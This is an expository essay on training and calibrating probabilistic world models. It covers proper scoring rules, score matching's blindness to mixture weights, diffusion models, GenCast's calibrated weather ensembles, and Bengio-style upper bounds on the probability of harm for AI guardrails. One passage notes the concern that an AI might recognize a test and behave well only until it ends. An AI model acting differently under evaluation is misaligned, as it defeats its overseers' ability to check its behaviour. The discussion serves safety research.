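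For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the energy is (y − μ)²/(2σ²), so the score is (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ². Suppose the temperature in a room has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The expected score is then (4 + (20 − μ)²)/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ², and the honest report does best:

| Reported mean | Reported standard deviation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | −0.125 |
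| 20 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 4 | −0.055 |
| 22 | 2 | 0.000 |

None of these calculations used the Gaussian's normalizing constant, σ√(2π). Adding 10 to every energy wouldn't change any of the scores, but doubling every energy would halve σ² and raise the expected score of the honest report from −0.125 to 0. The rule therefore fixes the scale of the energies, which is otherwise arbitrary, but not their overall level.

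The Laplacian makes the rule slow to compute for images, since a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 components, each with its own second derivative. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that large-scale models rarely use direct score matching for this reason. The rule also has LeCun's canyon problem. If the data lie exactly on a curve, the rule's score at the data is −1/σ², which falls from −100 to −10,000 as σ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01.

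### Other local rules

The logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that depends on the reported density only through its value at the actual outcome. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, also allowed rules to use the first m derivatives of the density at that point, and found new proper rules for every even m and none for odd m. None of the new rules needs the normalizing constant Z, and any other proper rule of this kind combines one of them with the logarithmic score. The Hyvärinen score is an example with m = 2, the case that Ehm and Gneiting (2012) characterized in full in *Local proper scoring rules of order two*.

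These results require the outcome to be a single number in an interval, the densities to be smooth and positive throughout, and the boundary terms from the integration by parts to vanish. Each rule is built from a function that must be concave for the rule to be proper and strictly concave for it to be strictly proper.

The last condition can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a model forecasts how long a machine will run before it breaks, with density proportional to exp(−λy) for positive y. The energy is λy, its slope is λ and its second derivative is 0, so the Hyvärinen score is λ²/2 for every y. This score is lowest, and therefore best, at λ = 0, which would mean the machine never breaks. Parry and colleagues give a version for positive outcomes, which amounts to scoring the logarithm of y. For this model, it equals λ²y²/2 − 2λy, up to a constant. If the true rate is r, its expected value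 is (λ/r)² − 2λ/r, which is lowest at λ = r.

Leaving out Z can simplify small problems too. In an example from Parry and colleagues, readings follow a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but each reading y is recorded only with probability k(y). Maximum likelihood requires an integral that depends on θ. The Hyvärinen score gives an explicit estimate of θ, the average of y − κ′(y), where κ is the logarithm of k. For example, if k(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−y)), then κ′(y) is the probability of missing a reading y, so the estimate is the average of each recorded reading minus its probability of being missed.

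A probability over discrete outcomes can't be differentiated with respect to the outcome, so *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) links each outcome to some neighbours and lets the rule use only the reported probabilities of the actual outcome and its neighbours. Every outcome must have a positive probability. The paper shows that, under a further condition on the links, any proper local rule is the logarithmic score, a sum of terms that each involve one group of mutual neighbours, or a combination of the two. The group terms don't need Z because they depend only on ratios between probabilities, whereas the logarithmic score needs the probability itself.

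One such rule, ratio matching, suits the yes-or-no statements in Bengio's design. If an energy function covers 300 statements at once, Z has 2^300 terms. We take the actual combination of true and false statements, flip one statement and compare the two energies. The logistic function turns the difference into a probability for that statement given the other 299. We do this for every statement and add up the Brier scores, which requires computing 301 energies. Using the logarithmic score instead gives the pseudo-likelihood, which Julian Besag introduced in 1975. Both rules are strictly proper if all probabilities are positive, so one can train a joint distribution, whose probabilities are consistent with one another, without computing Z.

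### Noise-contrastive estimation

Another approach is to learn ln Z from data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, train a model to tell real outcomes from artificial ones, which they draw from a known distribution n(y). If there are ν artificial outcomes for every real one, the model's probability that y is real is:

P(real|y) = exp(−E(y) − c) / (exp(−E(y) − c) + ν n(y))

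The number c stands in for ln Z, and training adjusts it along with the energy function. This works because n(y) is already normalized, so it provides a fixed reference level.

In the cup example, suppose we know the energies 1, 2 and 4 but not Z, and we generate one artificial outcome per real one, choosing uniformly among the three possible outcomes. The cup stays upright in 71% of real outcomes and 33% of artificial ones, so 68% of the upright outcomes are real. The formula gives 68% only if c ≈ −0.65, which means Z ≈ 0.52, as before.

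In simulations by Gutmann and Hyvärinen, the method offered a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than score matching, contrastive divergence and a version of maximum likelihood that estimates Z by sampling. They also applied it to models of natural images. However, c is only an estimate, and *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) points out that the fitted density generally doesn't integrate to exactly one. *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty about Z by giving it a prior and computing a posterior. The problem is harder for a world model because Z(x) differs between situations, so the model has to learn a function instead of a single number.

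The user also has to choose the artificial outcomes. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018) generates them from the real ones and proves that score matching is a limiting case of this method.

### Scoring draws from the model

Some models can produce outcomes but can't compute a density for them, normalized or not. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, needs only such draws. For a single number it is:

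CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

Here y is the actual outcome, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the model, and E stands for an average, not an energy. The first term penalizes draws that are far from the outcome. The second term rewards spread among the draws. Without this term, the model would score best by always predicting the median.

Suppose a model predicts where a ball will stop. Its three draws are 2, 4 and 6 metres, and the ball stops at 5 metres. The draws are on average 1.67 metres from the outcome and 2.67 metres from each other. The estimated score is the first average minus half the second, or 1.67 − 1.33 ≈ 0.33. If all three draws had been 4 metres, the score would have been 1. The CRPS also equals the Brier score for the statement "the outcome is at most t", integrated over all thresholds t.

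The energy score extends the CRPS to outcomes with several components by using the distance between points instead of the absolute difference. Gneiting and Raftery discuss both rules, which are strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The energy score's name comes from an analogy with potential energy in physics. The score is unrelated to a model's energy E(x,y), and one can compute it for a model that has no energy function.

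These rules could suit a JEPA that draws its latent variable z at random and predicts an encoding for each draw. The target encoder would have to stay fixed, because training it on the same score could make it collapse. If a model has only an energy function, drawing samples is hard, as it is for Boltzmann machines.

### Clusters that are far apart

The main weakness of the Hyvärinen score is that it barely registers how probability is divided between separate clusters of outcomes. Suppose harmless outcomes lie around −10 and harmful ones around +10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful cluster has weight w. The log-density gradient is:

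∇ ln p(y) = −(y + 10) r(y) − (y − 10)(1 − r(y))

r(y) = (1 − w) / (1 − w + w exp(20y))

Here r(y) is the probability that an outcome at y belongs to the harmless cluster. At y = 9, r(y) is practically zero whether the weight w is 50% or 0.1%, so the gradient is 1 in both cases. The weight affects the gradient only where r(y) is not close to 0 or 1, which is around y = 0 if w is 50% and around y = 0.35 if w is 0.1%. Outcomes between −1 and 1 occur about once in 10^19 draws.

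The two clusters are valleys in the energy. Changing w from 50% to 0.1% raises the floor of the harmful valley by 6.9 relative to the other but doesn't change its shape. Finding the difference in height from slopes alone would require following them across the ridge between the valleys, where there are no data.

The effect is easiest to see next to a much smaller mistake. Suppose half of all outcomes are harmful. One model puts the harmful cluster at +11 instead of +10, and another gives it a weight of 0.1% instead of 50%. Their expected scores exceed that of an honest report by these amounts:

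| Scoring rule | Cluster at +11 | Weight of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen | 0.25 | 2 × 10^−20 |
| Logarithmic | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| CRPS | 0.07 | 4.7 |

The Hyvärinen score is strictly proper here, so reporting the true distribution gives the lowest expected score, but the difference of 2 × 10^−20 is too small to detect in any training run.

Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities*, noted that score matching can't distinguish between different weightings of components that don't overlap. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, proved that the Fisher divergence between two mixtures of the same two Gaussians goes to zero as the Gaussians move apart, whatever the weights. In one of their examples, with clusters closer together than ±10, the data came from an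 equal mixture and the model gave one cluster only 0.1% of the probability, but the divergence was just 7.6 × 10^−7. Score matching can also miss a cluster that is in the model but not in the data. When the data came from a single cluster and the model put 99.9% of its probability on another one, the divergence was only 1.6 × 10^−6.

*Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) identifies when this is more than a numerical problem. A Fisher divergence of zero implies that the two distributions are equal if the possible outcomes form one connected region, but not if they form separate regions with zero probability in between. In that second case, even unlimited data would not determine the regions' weights.

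Higher derivatives don't help, because they too are nearly the same for both weights wherever outcomes are likely. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching second derivatives doesn't remove the problem, so the higher-order rules of Parry and colleagues don't solve it.

Discrete outcomes have the same problem. Suppose an alarm sounds if and only if someone is injured, apart from a one-in-a-million chance of a missed injury and the same chance of a false alarm. The true probability of an injury is 0.1%, but a model gives 50%. Under both probabilities, an injury is almost certain if the alarm sounds and almost impossible if it doesn't. Ratio matching compares only these conditional probabilities, so the model's error adds just 2 × 10^−9 to the expected score. Scoring the injury forecast directly would add 0.25 to the expected Brier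 score. Similarly, Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022) found in *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* that a discrete version of the Fisher divergence identified the weights of two Poisson distributions when they overlapped, but barely changed with the weights when they didn't.

Noise-contrastive estimation can avoid the problem only if the artificial outcomes reach both clusters. A common choice is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the data. If the harmful cluster at +10 has a weight of 0.1%, that distribution has a mean of −9.98 and a standard deviation of 1.18, so the harmful cluster is 17 standard deviations from the mean. The model can then classify every outcome near +10 as real, whatever weight it gives the cluster. A much wider distribution would fix this in one dimension, but covering every possible cluster of video frames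 is harder.

### Attempts to recover the weights

Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues suggest sorting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each and weighting each model by the number of examples in its cluster. This normalizes over a handful of clusters instead of all outcomes. In a world model the weights depend on the situation x, and most situations occur only once, so counting examples isn't enough to set the weights. A classifier would have to predict the cluster from x, and with two clusters this is the kind of yes-or-no prediction that Bengio wants.

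To bridge the gap, Zhang and colleagues mix the data with draws from a broad Gaussian, train an energy model on the mixture by score matching, and subtract the Gaussian afterwards. For four separate clusters with weights from 10% to 40%, this reduced the divergence between the true distribution and the model from 3.52 to 0.17. But the subtraction requires Z, which they computed by numerical integration. This was feasible because their outcomes had only two dimensions.

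Two papers from 2026 make the limits more precise. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* proves a similar result for data that follow one of two regression lines. At a fixed noise level, the training signal for the weights vanishes as the lines move apart. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Score Matching in Gaussian Mixtures* reports a failure on data without separate clusters. When the researchers fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to a single Gaussian, gradient descent on the Fisher divergence settled on a wrong distribution. It recovered the right one almost perfectly when they averaged the squared difference over the model's distribution instead of the data's.

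*When Scores Learn Geometry* reports a similar result for data near a thin surface, such as photographs among all possible images. As the noise level σ shrinks, the log-density gradient carries more information about where the surface lies than about how the data are distributed over it, by a factor that grows like 1/σ². The paper proposes learning the surface's geometry as the more attainable goal. That may be enough for LeCun's planner when it prepares for the worst case, but bounding the probability of harm requires knowing the distribution over the surface.

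Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. They compare estimating the weights from the original log-density gradient with estimating them after added noise has made the clusters overlap. Under their conditions, the worst-case squared error is at least twice as large without the noise. Diffusion models learn the gradient at many noise levels, so they can recover weights that score matching on the original data misses.

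### Learning a distribution and reporting a number

Even if an energy model has learned the right distribution, weights included, it doesn't directly give the probability of harm. That probability is the integral of exp(−E) over all harmful outcomes, divided by Z. Zhang and colleagues note that score matching postpones computing Z until after training, when it has to be done only once. But a world model has a different Z(x) in every situation, so Z would have to be computed again for each decision. Noise-contrastive estimation estimates ln Z, and therefore the density of any single outcome, but the integral over harmful outcomes still has to be computed.

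One can avoid both integrals by drawing samples from the model and counting how many are harmful. Rarer harms require more samples. Estimating a probability of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100,000 samples.

Those draws must also come from the right clusters in the right proportions. Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw from an energy model, repeatedly moves a point down the slope of the energy and adds random noise. Dennehy and colleagues point out that methods relying only on the log-density gradient behave almost identically for mixtures with different weights. With clusters at −10 and +10, a run that starts in the harmless cluster will almost never leave it, so its samples would include no harmful outcomes even if the energies were exactly right. Wenliang and Kanagawa compared four sampling methods on two-cluster mixtures with weights from 10% to 40%, and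 all four had difficulty finding the correct weight.

LeCun is therefore right that a model can learn a distribution from a proper scoring rule without computing Z, but this doesn't give Bengio the probability he needs. A predictor that answers the yes-or-no question directly can report that probability immediately, and the Brier and logarithmic scores penalize it heavily for reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 50%.

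## Diffusion models as a middle ground

A model trained with score matching learns little about how often separate clusters of outcomes occur, and sampling from it tends to get stuck in one cluster. Diffusion models, the technique behind many image and video generators, largely solve both problems by adding noise to the data. They define a normalized probability distribution, as Bengio wants, but like LeCun's energy models, they are trained without computing Z.

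### Learning by removing noise

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, train a single network at many noise levels. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take an example y from the data and choose a noise level σ.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get a noisy version ỹ.
3. Have the network compute an output s(ỹ, σ) from the noisy version and the noise level.
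4. Adjust the network to reduce ½σ²‖s(ỹ, σ) − (y − ỹ)/σ²‖².

The target (y − ỹ)/σ² points from the noisy version back to the original. The network can't match it exactly, because many originals could have produced the same ỹ, so it does best by outputting the average target. That average is the log-density gradient of the noisy data:

∇ ln p_σ(ỹ) = (E[y|ỹ] − ỹ) / σ²

E[y|ỹ] is the average of the originals that could have led to ỹ, and it is also the best guess of y under squared error. A network that removes noise as well as possible has therefore learned the gradient. No step requires Z or the second derivatives that make the Hyvärinen score slow to compute. Song and Ermon's network outputs the gradient directly, so it has no energy function.

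Noise also helps when the data lie on a thin surface. When Song and Ermon applied score matching to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the loss fluctuated irregularly. It converged once they added noise too faint for people to see.

### How noise restores the weights

Take the two clusters from before, with harmless outcomes around −10 and harmful ones around +10. Suppose the network receives a noisy outcome of 9:

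| Noise level σ | Best guess if 50% are harmful | Best guess if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 7.1 | −9.7 |

With little noise, the outcome must have come from the harmful cluster, however rare that cluster is, but with heavy noise it could have come from either cluster. If harmful outcomes are rare, a harmless outcome with a lot of noise is the more likely explanation, so the network must have learned the clusters' weights to estimate the original outcome well. The log-density gradient at 9 is −0.02 in the first case and −0.19 in the second.

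Heavy noise also puts data where the weights matter. About one in 20 noisy outcomes lies between −1 and 1, compared with one in 10^19 without noise. Without noise, giving the harmful cluster a weight of 0.1% instead of 50% adds 2 × 10^−20 to the expected score. At σ = 10, the same change adds 0.007, or 0.7 after multiplying by σ² as in step 4.

The survey *Diffusion Models* reports that with a particular weighting of the noise levels, this kind of training implicitly maximizes likelihood. In the example, the penalties would then add up to 2.8, the same as for the logarithmic score. But the training signal is still weak for rare harms. If the true weight is 0.1% and the model gives 0.01%, the total penalty is only 0.0014.

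To produce a sample, one starts from pure noise at the highest level and works down through the levels:

x_i = x_{i+1} + (σ²_{i+1} − σ²_i) s(x_{i+1}, σ_{i+1}) + √(σ²_{i+1} − σ²_i) z

The second term moves the point along the gradient, and the third adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, with z drawn from a standard Gaussian. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) explain in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* that with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, this kind of process reverses the noising. A point can move between clusters in the early steps, when noise still connects them, and settles into one as the noise fades.

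Song and Ermon tested Langevin sampling on two clusters with weights of one fifth and four fifths. Without added noise, it produced the wrong proportions even with the exact gradients. It recovered the right proportions when they started with heavy noise and reduced it gradually. *On the Hardness of Sampling from Mixture Distributions via Langevin Dynamics* (2024) notes that sampling without added noise can take exponentially long to reach the right distribution.

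### A likelihood after training

Song and colleagues also found a way to compute a normalized density from the gradients. They replace the random process with a deterministic one, the probability-flow equation, which has the same distribution at every noise level. In the notation above, it is:

dx/dσ = −σ s(x, σ)

Starting from an outcome x, one follows this equation up to the highest noise level, where the density is a known Gaussian. One also keeps track of how much the flow stretches the space around the point:

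ln p(x) = ln p_noise(x_end) + ∫ ∇·(−σ s) dσ

Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the highest noise level is 10. The flow then multiplies every point by √101 ≈ 10.05. An outcome at 1 ends up at 10.05, where the density is 0.0241. Multiplying that density by 10.05 gives 0.242, the correct density at 1.

The flow only moves probability around, so the density integrates to one even if the network has learned the wrong gradients, which would make the density itself wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that when the gradients are imperfect, a low training loss doesn't guarantee that this density is close to the true one.

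The computation is also slow. Solving the equation takes many runs of the network for each outcome, and the integral requires a sum of derivatives, which Song and colleagues estimate with random vectors and average over several runs. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), the computation is feasible after training, but training on the likelihood would require solving the equation at every training step, which can take too much computation to be practical for large models.

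Song and colleagues nevertheless computed likelihoods for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values each, and reported the best result at the time for the version of the data they used. Normalized densities can therefore be computed for small images, but they don't directly give the probability of an event such as a cup falling.

### Counting simulated futures

A diffusion model can estimate the probability of an event by simulation. Given the current situation and a proposed action, it generates K futures with independent noise, and the fraction that contain the event is the estimate.

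If none of the sampled futures contains harm, the probability of harm may still be above zero. If that probability is p, the chance of seeing no harm in K independent samples is (1 − p)^K, or about exp(−pK). This drops to 5% when pK = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/K. A hundred harmless futures give a limit of 3%. A limit of one in a million needs about three million futures, and a person or program has to check each one for harm.

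This limit applies only to the model's own distribution. If a diffusion model trained on the factory's records learned only the speed theory, it could generate three million harmless futures with the gate open, even though the posterior probability of an injury is 20%. Drawing more samples reduces sampling error but doesn't correct what the model learned. Sampling from several models that fit the records equally well would help only if at least one of them had learned the gate theory.

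### The evidence from weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the best place to check such probabilities, because forecasters can soon compare each forecast with the actual weather, and they have decades of data. Weather agencies already run ensembles, which are sets of simulations that each show one possible future. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a diffusion model from Google DeepMind that produces such ensembles. The model generates the weather 12 hours ahead from the two previous states, and repeats this 30 times to cover 15 days. Each state has more than 80 variables on a global grid, or about 87 million numbers in total.

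GenCast was trained on data from 1979 to 2018 and tested on 2019 against ENS, the leading physics-based ensemble. Both used 50 simulations. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS, the proper score that can be computed from draws alone, than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

They also tested calibration more directly. One test divides the spread of the ensemble by the typical error of its average. If the simulations typically differ from their average by 1 degree but the average is typically off by 2 degrees, the ratio is about 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. GenCast's ratio was usually close to 1. Another test ranks the actual outcome among the 50 simulations. If the ensemble is well calibrated, each of the 51 possible ranks should come up equally often, and GenCast's ranks were mostly even. GraphCast, an earlier model that makes a single forecast,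 was consistently overconfident when the researchers turned it into an ensemble by varying its starting conditions.

GenCast's probabilities were also useful for decisions. Suppose preparing for extreme heat costs a twentieth of the loss from being unprepared. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of extreme heat is above 5%, which means that at least three of the 50 simulations predict it. For this ratio and heat above the 99.99th percentile, GenCast's next-day forecasts improved on decisions based on historical frequencies by 1.9 times as much as ENS's forecasts did.

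These results are averages over many forecasts, and the developers did the testing themselves. They left rainfall out of the main results because they didn't trust the data. The calibration isn't due to diffusion alone, because part of the ensemble's spread came from varying the starting conditions, using a separate ensemble of estimates of the current weather.

Other diffusion models have been less well calibrated. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) found that small ensembles from StormCast, a regional model, were overconfident, and suggested adding uncertainty about the starting conditions. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared a diffusion model with a model trained directly on the CRPS. The diffusion ensemble was overconfident for many variables and lead times, while the CRPS-trained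 ensemble was much closer to calibrated. The diffusion model did produce sharper and more coherent storms, which shows that a model's samples can look realistic even when their frequencies are wrong.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses GenCast as the baseline for its successor, FGN, which drops diffusion and trains on the CRPS. So the best evidence that a learned model can give calibrated probabilities for a complex system no longer depends on diffusion.

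Rare events remain harder to predict. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* in which a physics-based model consistently beat GraphCast and two other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. None of the three is a diffusion model, so this doesn't show that GenCast would fail. But record-breaking events are by definition outside the range of past data, and many serious accidents would be too.

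Fifty simulations are also too few to rule out small risks. If none of them shows a disaster, the 95% upper limit on its probability is still about 6%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require about three million simulations, none showing a disaster. One GenCast forecast takes about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips, so three million would take about 400,000 hours of chip time.

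### Video models for robots and games

Researchers also use diffusion models to simulate what a robot or a game character would see after an action. *Navigation World Models* (2024), which LeCun co-wrote, trains one on encoded video frames. The model takes past frames and a navigation action and generates the next view. It is stochastic so that it can simulate environments with more than one possible future.

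There is much less evidence that such models give the right frequencies than there is for weather models. A robot rarely meets the same situation often enough to check whether an event forecast at 2% happens about 2% of the time, and a convincing video of a falling cup doesn't show that cups fall as often in reality as in the model's videos. Researchers have started to address this. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) aims to give controllable video models calibrated uncertainty, and *ConfAL-WM* (2026) uses confidence estimates to guide which data a world model learns from.

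### Guidance and distillation

Developers often change how a trained diffusion model generates samples, which can change the frequencies as well. One common change is guidance, which steers samples towards a condition c, such as a caption. By Bayes' rule, the gradient for samples that meet the condition is:

∇ ln p(x|c) = ∇ ln p(x) + ∇ ln p(c|x)

Song and colleagues use this formula to generate images of a chosen class. The formula gives the correct conditional distribution if both gradients are correct. But developers often multiply the second term by a weight w above 1 so that the samples match the condition more closely. The target then becomes proportional to p(x) p(c|x)^w.

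Suppose a cup falls in 10% of a model's videos, and the caption "an arm bumps a cup" fits 80% of the videos with a fall and 40% of the others. Among videos that fit the caption, 18% show a fall. With w = 3, that share rises to 47% in the target distribution. Other captions would make falls look rarer than they are. The samples can also deviate from the target distribution, because applying the weight at every noise level doesn't produce it exactly. Risk estimates based on counting samples should therefore use w = 1.

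Distillation trains a second, faster model to reproduce a diffusion model's samples in fewer steps. (The distillation behind V-JEPA is a different method.) If the faster model maps each starting noise to the same outcome as the original, every outcome keeps its frequency. Some methods instead penalize the faster model mainly for samples that the original would rarely produce. If 0.1% of the original's outcomes are harmful, a model that never produces them but otherwise matches the original has a penalty of only −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001. Its samples would look just as good, but counting the harmful ones would give a risk estimate of zero.

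### Where LeCun and Bengio's arguments apply

LeCun rejects diffusion models as world models. In his 2026 lecture, he lists them among the generative architectures that must predict every detail, and says that world models should not be video generators. His classification of training methods is less clear about diffusion, because diffusion training is both denoising autoencoding and score matching. In his 2025 talk, he put denoising autoencoders among the contrastive methods he advises against and score matching among the regularized methods he prefers.

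GenCast is a counterexample to LeCun's claim that generative prediction doesn't work for high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data, including scientific measurements. It also avoids the blurring he encountered with video. Each GenCast simulation is sharp, unlike GraphCast's forecasts, and only the average of the simulations is blurry. LeCun could reply that temperature and pressure are already abstract descriptions of the atmosphere, much like the encodings he wants, and that pixels contain far more irrelevant detail.

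Vincent Sitzmann of MIT draws the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, he says that a transformer used simply to predict the next pixels soon produces images that look like noise. His group developed Diffusion Forcing, a way to train diffusion models on sequences, in response. He sees video generators as a promising basis for robotics.

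Researchers on the probabilistic side value diffusion models for their samples. Price and colleagues argue that critical decisions often require knowing the range of possible scenarios and how likely each is. Bengio co-wrote a 2017 paper on variational walkback, which Song and colleagues cite as a related technique. But Bengio's argument against settling on a single theory applies to diffusion models too, and his Predictor wouldn't need to generate millions of futures. The advantage of simulated futures is that a person can look at them and see how the harm would happen.

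## Setting a limit on the probability of harm

Someone who watches a robot's simulated futures still needs a rule for when to stop the robot. One simple rule is to block any action whose probability of harm exceeds 1%. They can't apply this rule with a model that outputs only energies, because an energy doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

### Applying a 1% limit to energies

Suppose a robot is about to swing its arm near a bystander. The model gives "the arm hits someone" an energy of 5 and "the arm hits nobody" an energy of 2. By the Gibbs formula, the probability of harm is 1/(1 + exp(3β)), which depends heavily on the inverse temperature:

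| β | Probability of harm | Decision under a 1% limit | Energy gap that would mean 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | Block | 9.2 |
| 1 | 4.7% | Block | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.25% | Allow | 2.3 |

The energies are the same in all three rows, so we can't tell from them which decision is right.

One could set the limit on the energy itself, as in face detection, but LeCun and colleagues note that the right threshold is generally unknown when the system is built. Somebody has to choose it afterwards by testing the system on examples, which conformal methods do systematically. Examples of faces are easy to find, but choosing a threshold for injuries requires data that includes injuries or something close to them.

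### Many unlikely accidents

A system that looks for the lowest energy can also underestimate harm, because accidents can happen in many different ways. Suppose the robot's arm has one safe outcome with an energy of 2 and 1,000 different harmful ones, each with an energy of 9. With β = 1:

exp(−2) ≈ 0.135

1,000 × exp(−9) ≈ 0.123

P(harm) ≈ 0.123 / (0.135 + 0.123) ≈ 0.48

Each accident has a probability of only about 0.05%, but together they are almost as likely as the safe outcome. If we compared only the safe outcome's energy, 2, with the lowest energy among the accidents, 9, we would put the probability of harm at 0.09%. To get the right answer, we have to give the harmful outcomes a joint energy of −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βE), which is about 2.1 here.

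The value of β matters even more than before. The same energies give a 97% probability of harm if β = 0.5 and 0.08% if β = 2.

A JEPA that takes the minimum over its latent variable z has the same problem, since the minimum doesn't depend on how many values of z lead to an accident. A worst-case planner would account for the accidents, but it would treat a single accident the same as 1,000.

### Whether energy differences are enough

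A defender of energies could reply that a limit on harm doesn't require Z. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and the odds depend only on an energy difference:

odds of harm = exp(−β(E_harm − E_safe))

LeCun (2004) writes any probability model without zeros as an energy, E = C − (1/β) ln P, where C is an arbitrary constant shared by all the energies. Subtracting one energy from another cancels C but leaves the factor 1/β.

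Using E_harm and E_safe also does not avoid the sums over outcomes. They have to be joint energies, with E_harm covering every harmful outcome and E_safe every safe one, and the two sums add up to Z. Using them therefore saves computation only if there are few harmful and few safe outcomes, or if a network has learned the joint energies directly.

We could estimate β from experience. Suppose the energy gap was 3 on 10,000 past occasions and harm followed on 25 of them, a rate of 0.25%. Then β is about 2. If this β also gives the right frequencies for other energy gaps, the model has calibrated probabilities and we can apply the 1% limit to them. But a model trained with a margin loss may not have a single β that fits. LeCun (2006) acknowledges in his tutorial slides that for estimating probabilities, "differences of energies must be just so". Maximum likelihood training aims for exactly these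 differences, with β fixed in advance. The reply therefore works best for energy models trained as probabilistic models.

### A bound on the true probability

Even a good probability estimate may be too low in a particular case. In the factory example, averaging the speed and gate theories gave a 0.2 probability of injury with the gate open, so a manager with a limit of 0.3 would open it. If the gate theory is true, the probability is 0.4, and the manager would exceed the limit without knowing it.

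Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee can't underestimate the risk if it always follows its most worried member. The bound also takes into account the theories' posterior probabilities, since some theories are more plausible than others.

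The system would compute this bound during use, for each proposed action. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that testing a system beforehand isn't enough, because tests cover only selected cases and an AI might recognize a test and behave well until it ends.

The mathematics requires a list of theories, possibly infinite, that includes the true one. The true theory must have a prior probability above zero, and every theory must give a probability of harm for the proposed action. The proofs also use the exact posterior.

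The paper's first bound is for independent observations that all come from the same distribution. If no two theories predict the same distribution, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate, so at some point it becomes the most probable theory. From then on, we can take the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, which we'll call the cautious theory. This gives:

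posterior(true) × harm(true) ≤ posterior(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≤ posterior(true) × harm(cautious)

The first step holds because the cautious theory has the highest product, and the second because the true theory has the highest posterior. Dividing by posterior(true) shows that the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

The paper doesn't give the number of observations this takes. The bound also doesn't cover the factory, where the speed and gate theories predict the same records.

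### When the data are not independent

The paper's other bounds hold even if past actions influence later observations or different theories predict the same data. They rely on the fact that data generated by the true theory are unlikely to count heavily against it.

Suppose a coin is fair, but we start with a probability of 0.5 on the true theory and 0.5 on a rival theory in which the coin lands heads 90% of the time. After one toss, the posterior probability of the true theory is 0.357 if the coin lands heads and 0.833 if it lands tails. The inverses are 2.8 and 1.2, and their average is 2, which is also the inverse of the prior.

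In general, the inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever becomes very large. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price isn't expected to rise. If the stock had more than a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its current price, one could make money on average by buying it and selling if it got there. The inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs.

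This leads to what the paper calls the weak bound:

harm(true) ≤ max over theories of [posterior × harm] / (δ × prior(true))

The true theory's product can't exceed the maximum, and its posterior is at least δ × prior(true), so dividing the maximum by δ × prior(true) gives the bound. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

### How cautious the bounds are

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the true theory has a prior of 0.01. The denominator is then 0.001, so the weak bound multiplies every product by 1,000. Consider three theories:

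| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Product divided by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.0995 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Theory A has a posterior of 90%, and the risk of harm under it is one in 10,000. Yet A alone raises the bound to 0.09, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. More data wouldn't help, because the bound would be 0.10 even if A's posterior rose to 1. For the guardrail to allow the action, the risk under A would have to be below about one in 90,000. With all three theories, the bound is 0.25. In other cases the bound can exceed 1, and then it gives no information about the risk.

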